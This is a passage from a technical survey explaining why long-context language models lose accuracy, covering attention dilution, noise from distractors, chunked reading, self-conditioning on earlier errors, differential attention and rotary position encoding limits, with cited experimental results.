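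The gate changes outputs even when a head attends to relevant tokens, so the higher score may not come from removing the sink. Rizwan and colleagues tried gating in models of about a million parameters and did not reproduce the large drop in first-token attention. Across their four designs, the size of the sink and the model's preference for certain positions changed independently. This suggests that removing sinks alone would not make a model use its whole context more evenly.

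## Noise from irrelevant and competing tokens

Attention dilution is a drop in the attention weight on the evidence, whereas noise accumulation is a drop in how much the evidence contributes to a head's output relative to everything else in it. The two drops can differ greatly in size.

### Evidence against the rest of the sum

A head's output consists of the evidence's contribution and everyone else's:

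$$y = \alpha^* v^* + \sum_{j} \alpha_j v_j ,$$

where the star marks the evidence and $j$ runs over the other $n-1$ tokens. In a simplified model, every value vector has length 1 and the evidence scores $\Delta$ above each of the others. Every other token then has the weight $\alpha^* e^{-\Delta}$, and the ratio of the two parts is

$$\frac{\lVert \alpha^* v^* \rVert}{\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j v_j \rVert} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{\lVert \sum_j v_j \rVert} \approx \begin{cases} e^{\Delta}/\sqrt{n} & \text{if the other values are unrelated,} \\ e^{\Delta}/n & \text{if they share a direction.} \end{cases}$$

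The softmax denominator, which causes dilution, appears in both parts and cancels out. Unrelated vectors mostly offset each other, so the sum of $n$ of them grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong et al., 2026) applies the same fact to a head that attends equally to 8,192 tokens with uncorrelated values, whose output is only about 1/90 as large as a single value.

The table shows the ratio for a margin of 10. In the "slightly similar" column, any two of the other value vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.01, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

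| Tokens | Evidence's weight | Ratio, unrelated | Ratio, slightly similar | Ratio, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 700 | 210 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 220 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 70 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

At a million tokens, the evidence has a weight of 0.02 in every case, but its contribution can be 22 times the combined contribution of the other tokens or only about a fiftieth of it. Even a slight similarity between the other tokens' values changes this ratio a hundredfold. The attention weights alone therefore cannot show whether a head's output is still usable.

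The ratio can also overstate the harm. If all the filler pushes the output in one fixed direction, later layers can learn to discount that direction and still read evidence that points elsewhere. Noise does the most damage in the directions that later layers use to extract the answer. Other locker numbers would add noise in those directions, but a description of the corridor probably would not.

Scores also vary in practice. If the other tokens' scores are normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio for unrelated values at a million tokens falls from 22 to about 8. This happens because softmax is exponential, so the few highest-scoring tokens contribute disproportionately.

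### When one competitor scores higher

A single token can also cause a wrong answer by outscoring the evidence. Among many competitors, a few will match the query well by chance. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ competing scores is on average $3.2\sigma$ above the mean for $N = 1{,}000$ and $4.9\sigma$ above it for $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, slightly less than the earlier estimate of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

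The table sets $\sigma = 1$ and uses the estimate for the first of three thresholds the evidence may have to meet. Each threshold is a margin over the average competitor.

| What the evidence has to match | Margin needed | 1,000 competitors | 1,000,000 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest competitor | $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| The summed contribution of unrelated values | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N + \sigma^2$ | 4.5 | 7.9 |
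| The combined attention weight of all competitors | $\ln N + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ | 7.4 | 14.3 |

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues build a theorem on the first threshold. They assume that the evidence's score never exceeds $\gamma$, that the $N$ competitors' scores are independent and normal with mean 0, and that the model is right with probability at most $a_0$ whenever the evidence's weight is below some level $\rho$. With ordinary softmax, the accuracy $A_N$ then satisfies

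$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N .$$

The proof treats each competitor separately. A single competitor that scores at least $\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ can push the evidence's weight down to $\rho$ or below. All $N$ competitors must therefore stay below that score, and the bracket is the probability that any given one does. With $\gamma = 4$, $\rho = 1/2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $a_0 = 0$, accuracy is at most 97% for 1,000 competitors, 73% for 10,000 and 4% for 100,000.

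For ordinary softmax, the bound is far too loose. With $\gamma = 6$, it allows 99.9% accuracy among a million competitors, but the evidence's weight would be only about 0.0002, so the model should fail under the theorem's own assumption. The sum over all competitors sets the stricter limit. The highest competitor also matters because scaling up the scores can make the sum negligible only if no distractor outscores the evidence. If one does, scaling strengthens it relative to the evidence.

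### How well the theorem fits real models

Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, by measuring the attention each head gave to 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences. The scores were not normally distributed, and at 100 sentences they were not independent either. In Llama, the highest score was still within 7% of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations at all three sizes, but this agreement is partly luck. At 100 sentences, the formula gives 3.0 and Llama's highest score also averaged 3.0, whereas the highest of 100 normal scores averages 2.5. Real scores have more extreme values than the theorem assumes, which makes accidental competitors more likely.

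The behavioral tests are weaker evidence. GPT-4o had to find a fact in a novel that also contained several decoy versions of it. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer repeated a decoy, as the theorem would suggest. But a model with a constant 80% success rate would get ten out of ten about one time in nine, and accuracy did not fall between 300 and 1,000 sentences. Fitting the curve required a floor $a_0$ of 78%, which is implausibly high for a model that has lost the evidence.

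In another test, Gemma-3-4B read 50 sentences, some of which were decoys, identical to the evidence except that they gave a different number for the secret code. Accuracy was 67% with one decoy, 33% with two, 7% with five and 0% with 50. But nothing in the sentences marked one code as the right one, and random guessing would give 50%, 33%, 17% and 2%, so the result is weak evidence about attention. With ordinary filler instead of decoys, the same model made no errors at up to 400 sentences, or about 5,400 tokens.

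A fairer comparison kept the input at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and used questions with one correct answer, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records covered unrelated objects or different facts from the same fictional world. When every record named some character's castle in the same sentence pattern, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it is based on 36 valid answers. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong, so at least some of the errors occurred after the model had found the evidence.

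The most informative test removed competing passages from long inputs. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each required two passages, hidden among as many as 3,700 others. Its accuracy stayed around 65% up to 32,000 tokens and fell to 57% at 512,000. The researchers then used BM25, a keyword-based ranking formula, to keep only the 16 best-matching passages. For the questions where these included both required passages, accuracy at the longest length was 71%, compared with 60% on the same questions with the full text.

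But the filter lost some evidence for 21% of the questions, so overall accuracy was only 59%. Keeping 192 passages raised accuracy to 64%, seven points higher than with the full text (95% confidence interval: 0 to 14 points). Since filtering also shortens the input, the improvement could come from less noise, less dilution or more familiar positions.

### Splitting a long text into chunks

Reading a text in pieces also reduces the number of competing tokens, without discarding any text in advance. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work out when this is better than reading the text whole. In their system, each worker model reads one chunk and writes a partial answer, and a manager model combines them.

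They separate three sources of loss:

- Task noise is what the split itself destroys. It is the loss that remains even with the best possible partial answers and the best possible manager.
- Aggregator noise is the further loss from using the real manager on those perfect partial answers.
- Model noise is the further loss from using the workers' real partial answers.

Each is a ratio of scores, and the ratios multiply. If the split preserves 90% of the ideal score, the manager 95% of that and the workers 80% of the rest, the system gets 68% of the ideal score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses:

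$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aggregator}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\ln(\text{ratio}).$$

"Noise" here means any kind of error. Model noise includes anything that makes a model perform worse on longer inputs, such as attention saturation and unfamiliar positions as well as noise accumulation.

Xu and colleagues measured how model noise grows by giving models from 2024 the whole input at lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the task was to look up a value in a list, Llama-3.1-70B scored 100% up to 32,000 tokens, 91% at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000, while GPT-4o scored 100% at every length. GPT-4o had more trouble finding, for instance, the second-smallest number in a list, and its accuracy fell from 67% at 1,000 tokens to 33% at 128,000.

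Their main proposition is that chunking always outperforms a single model beyond some input length. This follows almost immediately from two assumptions, that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and that each chunk adds at most a constant loss. The data only partly support the first assumption. When the input doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama's loss on lookup rose about twentyfold, but GPT-4o's loss on the number task rose only 1.8-fold. Losses are logarithms, so a loss proportional to length means that accuracy decays exponentially, and the proposition would hold even if both systems were almost always wrong.

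The practical results are more convincing. The table compares scores for reading 128,000-token inputs whole with scores for reading them in chunks, using the best of the tested chunk sizes (1,000 to 64,000 tokens). Scores range from 0 to 1, but the measure differs between tasks.

| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, whole | Llama-3.1-70B, chunks | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
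| Look up a value | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Find the k-th number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Open questions | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Summarize | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Name a hidden speaker | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

On the number task, both models did better with the list split into chunks than GPT-4o did with the whole list. Chunking helped on every task except identifying the hidden speaker, which requires a model to use conversations spread over an entire script. Llama scored 0.04 on that task with chunks of 1,000 tokens.

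Success also depends on what the workers report. If the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, each worker has to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the overall second-smallest may be the smallest in its chunk. A planner model that rewrote the instructions this way improved the results.

Very small chunks often gave worse results than medium ones. Llama scored 0.15 on the multiple-choice questions with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 0.46 with chunks of 4,000. Lost context explains some of the lower score, but more chunks also create more chances for a false answer. If a worker with no evidence in its chunk produces a false answer 2% of the time, at least one of 128 workers will do so about 92% of the time, and the manager must then choose between competing answers. Splitting a text therefore moves some of the competition from the attention weights to the manager's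 input.

### Errors that the model adds itself

When a model works through many steps, its earlier output, including any mistakes, becomes part of its input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of these mistakes from the effect of length. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

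The researchers then changed the share of wrong answers in the history while keeping its length and format the same. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled length better than smaller ones but were just as susceptible to past errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token training, since the most likely continuation of an error-filled record contains more errors.

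Self-conditioning could also explain part of the rising error rate that Guo and colleagues saw when GPT-4o solved swapping puzzles. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of annotated failures from three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

Showing the model only the most recent turns helped in the running-total task, as did having it reason before each answer. Dropping older turns works because each step needs nothing older than the last total. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate whatever the error rate in their history. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the system removed the reasoning from previous turns.

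Reasoning does not help as much when the earlier mistake concerns the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On a set of ten competition problems, one failed solution lowered accuracy from 65% to 41% for Qwen3-32B and from 52% to 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 89% to 88% for GPT-5. Typical losses were 10 to 20 percentage points. Correct solutions generally improved accuracy, so the extra text itself did not cause the losses.

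Labeling the failed solution as wrong did not restore accuracy. In a puzzle whose solutions are arithmetic expressions, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the failed one than attempts made from scratch were. The harm may come from the failed solution's relevance to the new attempt, which would explain the contrast with the running-total task. A failed proof contains steps that look useful for proving the same result, whereas a wrong total at turn 40 offers little guidance for the addition at turn 100.

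*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in multiple-choice science questions, where more than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open models repeated a mistake already in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds the effect in small models acting as agents, which often repeat a tool call that has just failed. It also notes that clearing the context to prevent this repetition removes the explanation of the failure.

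Experiments on newer agents confirm that past errors are also information. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents after they had saved a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share of remaining entries the models got right from 51% to 66%, compared with a note of the same length that contained no useful information. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value instead lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The rewritten history looked cleaner and contained the correct value, but it no longer showed that the saved value still needed fixing.

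*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that have recovered from one error recover from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. This shows that one mistake does not always start a decline, but it does not prove that agents learn from the first error, because those that recover once may be more capable or have easier tasks.

### Attention that subtracts noise

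If much of the noise is the same wherever a head looks, the model could measure it and subtract it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Transformer*, do this by computing two sets of attention weights and taking the difference:

$$y = \big(\operatorname{softmax}(e^{(1)}) - \lambda\, \operatorname{softmax}(e^{(2)})\big)\, V ,$$

where $e^{(1)}$ and $e^{(2)}$ are the scores from two queries, $V$ contains the values and $\lambda$ is a learned number. Suppose the first set gives the evidence 0.30 of the weight and the filler 0.70, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the difference leaves 0.265 for the evidence and 0.035 for the filler, so the evidence goes from less than half the filler's weight to more than seven times as much.

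Subtraction works only if both sets of attention weights are spread over the filler in the same pattern. If the weights are concentrated on different filler tokens, subtraction adds noise. A distractor is harder to cancel than filler, because the second query has to match the distractor about as well as the first does while matching the evidence less well. Subtraction therefore addresses the sum of many small contributions more directly than a single strong competitor.

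The 2025 paper on the differential transformer reports lower prediction loss than a standard transformer at various model sizes and amounts of training. But *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) found that the design needed considerably more computation and memory in practice than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. It also became unstable in large training runs. The design rescaled each head's output to a standard size, which meant multiplying the output by about 90 for a head that spread its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens.

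The second version, which the Microsoft researchers released in January 2026, drops the rescaling and generates text about as fast as a standard transformer. It also computes $\lambda$ separately for each token and head. This could matter for long inputs, since the filler's share of the weight grows with length and the best $\lambda$ changes with it. In training runs on trillions of tokens, the prediction loss after the first trillion was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than a standard transformer's. The runs were unfinished at release, and Ye and colleagues had not yet tested whether the design reduces context rot.

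It is also uncertain whether noise cancellation explains the gains. *NDT* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis, argues that the two sets of weights may help by specializing in different aspects of the text, and proposes adding them rather than subtracting. Models with ordinary attention also sometimes learn to subtract without being designed to. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of heads in speech-recognition models that read the same positions but write what they read in opposite directions, which cancels part of the attention they both give to irrelevant sound. Ye and colleagues had assumed that training would rarely find such pairs, because two separate sets of parameters would have to become exact opposites. Partly opposite parameters are apparently enough to be useful, so standard models may already have some of the benefit of differential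 attention.

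## Unfamiliar positions as a fourth explanation

Compression, noise and saturation all get worse with length because a longer input has more tokens. But a longer input can also put the evidence farther from the question, at a distance that was rare or absent in training. The model might then miss the evidence even if nothing else competed with it.

### One rotating pair

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, treat the attention score under rotary encoding, often called RoPE, as a sum of waves, one for each rotating pair of coordinates. For two tokens at distance $m$, it is

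$$S(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} a_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n), \qquad \omega_n = B^{-n/h} .$$

The content of the two tokens determines each wave's size $a_n$ and starting angle $\varphi_n$. Each wave's speed $\omega_n$ is the same for all tokens and depends on the number of pairs $h$ and a constant $B$, called the base.

Suppose the base is 10,000, the slowest pair's wave has size 3, and the query and key point the same way at distance zero.

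| Distance | Angle in radians | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 8,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 16,000 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 32,000 | 3.2 | −3.0 |

In a model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens, this pair always raised the score of a matching key. At 32,000 tokens, it lowers that score and raises the score of a key that started out pointing the opposite way. Neither happened in training, so the model never learned to compensate. The fastest pair doesn't cause this problem, because it turns through every angle even in a short text.

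*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) explains that a larger base spreads the rotations over a longer text. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000. According to Wu and colleagues, its slowest pair completes about a hundredth of a turn in 32,768 tokens, while its fastest completes 5,215 turns. But pairs of intermediate speed still reach new angles when the input is longer than any training text.

### Beyond the training length

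In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts of about 4,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives average RULER scores for their 3-billion-parameter models.

| Position encoding | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rotary | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard rotary on half the coordinates | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
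| Fast rotation only | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Standard rotary, extended with YaRN | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| Fast rotation on half the coordinates | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| The same, with scores scaled by length | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

Attention saturation cannot explain the collapse at 8,000 tokens, because doubling the number of tokens raises the margin required for the evidence by only $\ln 2$, about 0.7. YaRN restored the score without retraining, mainly by slowing the rotation so that the angles stayed within the familiar range.

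The bottom two rows show a smaller effect of dilution. In these models, half the coordinates do not rotate, and the remaining pairs each make at least two full turns within the training length, so longer texts introduce no new angles. The score still halved by 16,000 tokens, but scaling the attention scores with length prevented most of that loss.

Wertheimer and colleagues trace the collapse to the attention sink. In Llama 3 8B and two other models, queries and keys form tight clusters that point away from each other, so most attention scores are negative. The first token's key is very short, which keeps its score near zero and therefore above most others. Beyond the training length, the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions turn far enough to make the clusters spread and overlap. Some irrelevant keys then get positive scores and draw attention weight away from the first token.

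In Llama 3, the sink's attention weight was stable up to the training length of 8,000 tokens and then fell toward zero. Without the rotation, the weight stayed roughly constant over the same lengths, so the number of tokens was not the main cause of the fall.

Methods for extending a context window mostly try to keep the angles within the range used in training. Position interpolation divides every position by the same factor, so a fourfold extension gives token 32,000 the angles of token 8,000. This makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN avoids most of that problem by slowing the pairs that rotate slowly and leaving the fast ones almost unchanged. LongRoPE searches for a separate scaling factor for each pair and, with further training in several steps, extends the window beyond 2 million tokens.

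It is easy to overestimate how well a model's context window has been extended. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model whose RoPE base is too small can still predict the next token well in a long text but fail to retrieve information from it. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the length at which performance begins to drop significantly, along with any decline on short texts.

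### Rare distances in training

A model can also get too little training on some distances between tokens, even within its training length. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a text of $L$ tokens contains only $L - i$ token pairs at distance $i$. In a text of 2,048 tokens, distance 1 occurs 2,047 times and distance 2,047 occurs once.

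Even if every training text filled the window, only about 25% of token pairs would be more than half a window apart, and about 6% more than three quarters. Many real texts are shorter, which lowers these shares. In SlimPajama, a large public collection of training text, they were below 20% and 5% for a window of 2,048 tokens.

An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on this collection, with windows of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. They then hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length and recorded the longest text in which each model could still find at least two. The model with the larger window reached 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But by the time each model could handle 1,280 tokens, its training had included pairs of tokens that far apart about 100 billion times. This suggests that how often a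 model trains on a given distance matters more than the size of its window, though two small models are weak evidence.

The researchers also changed the positions in existing models without retraining them. Their method, STRING, replaces the largest distances with smaller ones that occurred more often in training. In a window of 120,000 tokens, for instance, it treats a token 100,000 positions back as if it were 60,128 positions back. Nearby tokens keep their true distances. RULER scores at 128,000 tokens rose substantially:

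| RULER task | Llama 3.1 70B | With STRING | Qwen2 72B | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding needles | 78.9 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 91.2 |
| Following chains of references | 59.2 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 98.4 |
| Aggregating items | 39.8 | 50.0 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Answering questions | 47.6 | 63.0 | 47.2 | 52.2 |
| All 13 tasks | 66.6 | 81.7 | 53.7 | 84.6 |

The text and the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the gains cannot come from less filler or a larger memory. The gains also varied by task. On another benchmark, Llama's score for looking up values rose from 2% to 76%, but its score for summarizing barely changed.

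Familiar positions may not be the whole reason for the gains, as how a method rearranges the positions evidently matters too. An and colleagues also set several other methods to avoid the largest distances, but these helped much less. Across seven models, the average score for finding four needles was 67.8 with the original positions, 70.5 with YaRN and 85.7 with STRING.

### Limits of the encoding itself

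Rotary encoding may have limits that training cannot remove, even though more training should make unfamiliar distances familiar. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that rotary encoding loses two properties as the context grows. Attention no longer favors near positions over much farther ones, and a key that outscores another at one position may score lower at a different position. The probability of each failure approaches 50%.

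The wave formula shows how a preference for the evidence over a distractor can reverse. Over a long text, the fast waves rise and fall so often that their sum behaves like random noise with mean zero and variance $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum a_n^2$. Suppose the slow pairs give the evidence a steady lead of 2 over the distractor, and $\sum a_n^2$ for the fast waves in the score difference is 4. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the distractor scores higher at about 8% of distances. If the sum is 16, the distractor scores higher at 24% of distances. As the text grows, more pairs turn often enough to count as fast, so the steady lead shrinks and the noise increases.

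Raising the base makes more pairs rotate slowly, but slow pairs hardly change from one token to the next, so they cannot distinguish neighboring positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which any given comparison between two keys must have one problem or the other. The proof covers a single head, and a model's many heads could divide the work, but Du and colleagues report that multiple heads and layers do not overcome the limits in practice. Still, some models find a distinctive fact among a million tokens almost every time, so these limits do not rule out simple retrieval at that length.

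Wu and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by strengthening or weakening the fast pairs without retraining. Typical gains were probably smaller.

Rounding can also make positions less precise. Moving every token by the same number of positions should leave attention scores unchanged, because the distances between tokens stay the same. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that this shift slightly changed the scores in LLaMA-2-7B when the model computed in bfloat16. The first token caused most of the discrepancy, and the scores among the other tokens stayed the same when the researchers excluded it.

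In *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, Liu (2026) argues that precision also limits how large the base can be. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair of coordinates turns for thousands of tokens before a coordinate near 1 changes by one bfloat16 step. Liu concludes that models face a "hard precision wall" beyond a million tokens, whatever their architecture or training. This is too strong, since faster pairs still distinguish nearby positions and a model can compute rotations in a more precise format. Liu also argues that rotation errors accumulate from layer to layer, but each layer rotates newly computed queries and keys.

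Some of a model's rotation may be unnecessary. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) found in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* that one band of rotary dimensions consistently has unusually large values, and that removing the rotation from the dimensions below it at inference had little effect. Chiang and Yogatama showed in a controlled experiment in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that rotation causes models to make little use of certain dimensions. But Wertheimer and colleagues found that leaving half the coordinates unrotated did not help their models beyond the training length as long as slowly rotating pairs remained in the other half.

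### An account with three factors

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) combine the position and attention saturation explanations. They argue that models cannot use their full context windows because long distances are rare in training, the position signal fades with distance, and the margin that softmax requires grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The margin argument matches the formula for attention saturation, but the two about position are weaker.

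Under the paper's bound, training changes the attention between two positions by at most an amount proportional to $p$, the probability that the pair contributes to training. Attention over very rare distances would then stay close to its random starting values. However, the proof counts only the part of the gradient that passes through that pair. The same matrices produce queries and keys at every position, so training on short distances also changes the scores at long ones.

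On the fading signal, Mohsin and colleagues prove that the average of many cosines approaches zero with distance if their speeds are evenly spaced, but the speeds in rotary embeddings are not. With a base of 10,000, about a quarter of the dimension pairs have turned by a radian or less after 1,000 tokens. Each pair's contribution also keeps oscillating at full size rather than fading.

The paper does not measure how much each factor contributes. It calls the shortfall a "mathematical necessity", although it lists giving models more long-distance examples as one remedy.

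### A threshold at 43% of the window

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) explain a sudden drop in accuracy by an information bottleneck, noise accumulation, attention saturation and rotary encoding. They gave 1,000 reading-comprehension questions to Qwen2.5-7B and scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The average score was 0.565 for texts that filled less than 40% of the 131,072-token window and 0.278 for texts that filled more than half. They place the drop at 43.2% of the window, or about 56,000 tokens.

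The study measured only these scores. It defined quantities for how concentrated attention is and how information flows from input to output, but did not compute them, so it provides no evidence about which mechanism caused the drop.

Length may not be the cause either. Wang and colleagues used texts at their natural length, which they consider stronger causal evidence than cutting or padding them. The short and long inputs therefore differed in their content and questions as well as their length. The shortest came from SQuAD, which uses short passages, and the rest from NarrativeQA, which uses long stories. The switch between datasets cannot explain a drop at 43%, because the texts on both sides of that point came from NarrativeQA, but the longer stories may still have had harder questions.

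The location of the threshold is also uncertain. All five detection methods searched only between 30% and 60% of the window, and four shared the same filtering steps, so their agreement is weak evidence. The analysis also excluded every answer with a score of exactly 0 or 1, which removed complete failures along with perfect answers.

The paper's prediction from rotary encoding does not follow from its formula. The paper assumes a value it calls typical for models of this size, at which the slowest pair of dimensions completes a turn after 62,832 tokens, or 48% of the window. The formula then multiplies this length by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at 19% to 24% of the window. Wang and colleagues leave out this step and report a close match. They attribute the remaining difference to attention or an information bottleneck, again without measuring either.

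### Predictions that set this explanation apart

If unfamiliar positions cause the loss, accuracy should fall even when no visible text separates the evidence from the question. A tester could check this by skipping thousands of position numbers between the two, or by hiding the filler from attention without changing the positions. Under the other three explanations, accuracy should not fall in either case, because no extra visible tokens take up storage, dilute the attention weights or add noise.

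Changing the positions while keeping the text the same should also restore accuracy, as YaRN and STRING did. Recovery after longer training supports this explanation less strongly, because training on long texts can also teach a model to give the evidence a larger margin. *Shuffle the Context* found that, even after standard training on long texts, accuracy still depended strongly on where the evidence was. Training models to make the same predictions when parts of a text had different position numbers made them more robust.

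If unfamiliar positions cause the loss, accuracy should depend more on the distance between evidence and question than on the total length of the input. When the question comes last, evidence at the beginning should be hardest to find. An and colleagues observed this in most of the 13 open models they tested, with failures concentrated in the first third of the text. The older pattern, in which evidence in the middle was hardest to find, does not fit this explanation. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, report that modern models still show the weakness in the middle and a preference for recent text, whereas Queen and Zou's retests found that the weakness in the middle had largely disappeared.

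Hong and colleagues found that models do better when the filler's sentences are in random order. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain this either, because shuffling changes neither the length of the input nor the set of distances between its tokens.

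## Experiments that separate length from content

A longer input usually contains more tokens and also more text that could mislead the model. To separate the two, a tester can add neutral filler, hide the same filler from attention while the position numbers keep counting through it (masking), or replace it with distractors of the same total length. The four explanations predict different results:

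| Explanation | Visible neutral filler | Masked filler | Distractors instead of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | Some loss, unless the model discards the filler | No loss | More loss, because distractors are harder to discard |
| Noise accumulation | Little loss if the filler's values cancel out | No loss | Large loss |
| Attention saturation | Loss once the text outgrows the margin | No loss | More loss, because distractors score higher |
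| Unfamiliar positions | Loss | The same loss | No extra loss |

Distractors should hurt performance more than filler does under every explanation except unfamiliar positions, so replacing filler with distractors cannot show which of the other three explanations is right.

### Reciting the evidence and still failing

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into two parts and put filler between them. They always kept the evidence in one piece and placed it first. In the exam questions (MMLU), the question came before the filler and the answer options after it. They also used school mathematics (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval) and a task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

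In a separate run, the researchers told each model to recite the problem word for word and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97.0% of the MMLU problems exactly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. In the addition task, Mistral 7B still recited 99% of the problems, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%.

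Recitation was not always perfect. For example, Mistral's rate on MMLU fell from 97.4% to 68.5% at the longest length. Even a perfect score proves less than the paper's title suggests, because a model recites one token at a time and the words it has just copied help it find the next one. In the MMLU test, the model had to name the right option immediately, so a single vector had to combine the question with all the options. Recitation shows that the evidence is still in the cache and that attention can reach it, but not that attention gathers all of it when the model has to solve the problem.

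The researchers then replaced the essays with whitespace, moved the whitespace in front of the evidence so that the evidence was next to the question, and finally masked the filler. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of filler in each version.

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Whitespace before evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
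| Adding variables | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Whitespace hurt performance less than essays in every task, so the filler's content mattered. But even with the filler masked, the MMLU score fell by 21.1 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It attended to exactly the same tokens as in the short version, so only the difference in positions can explain that loss.

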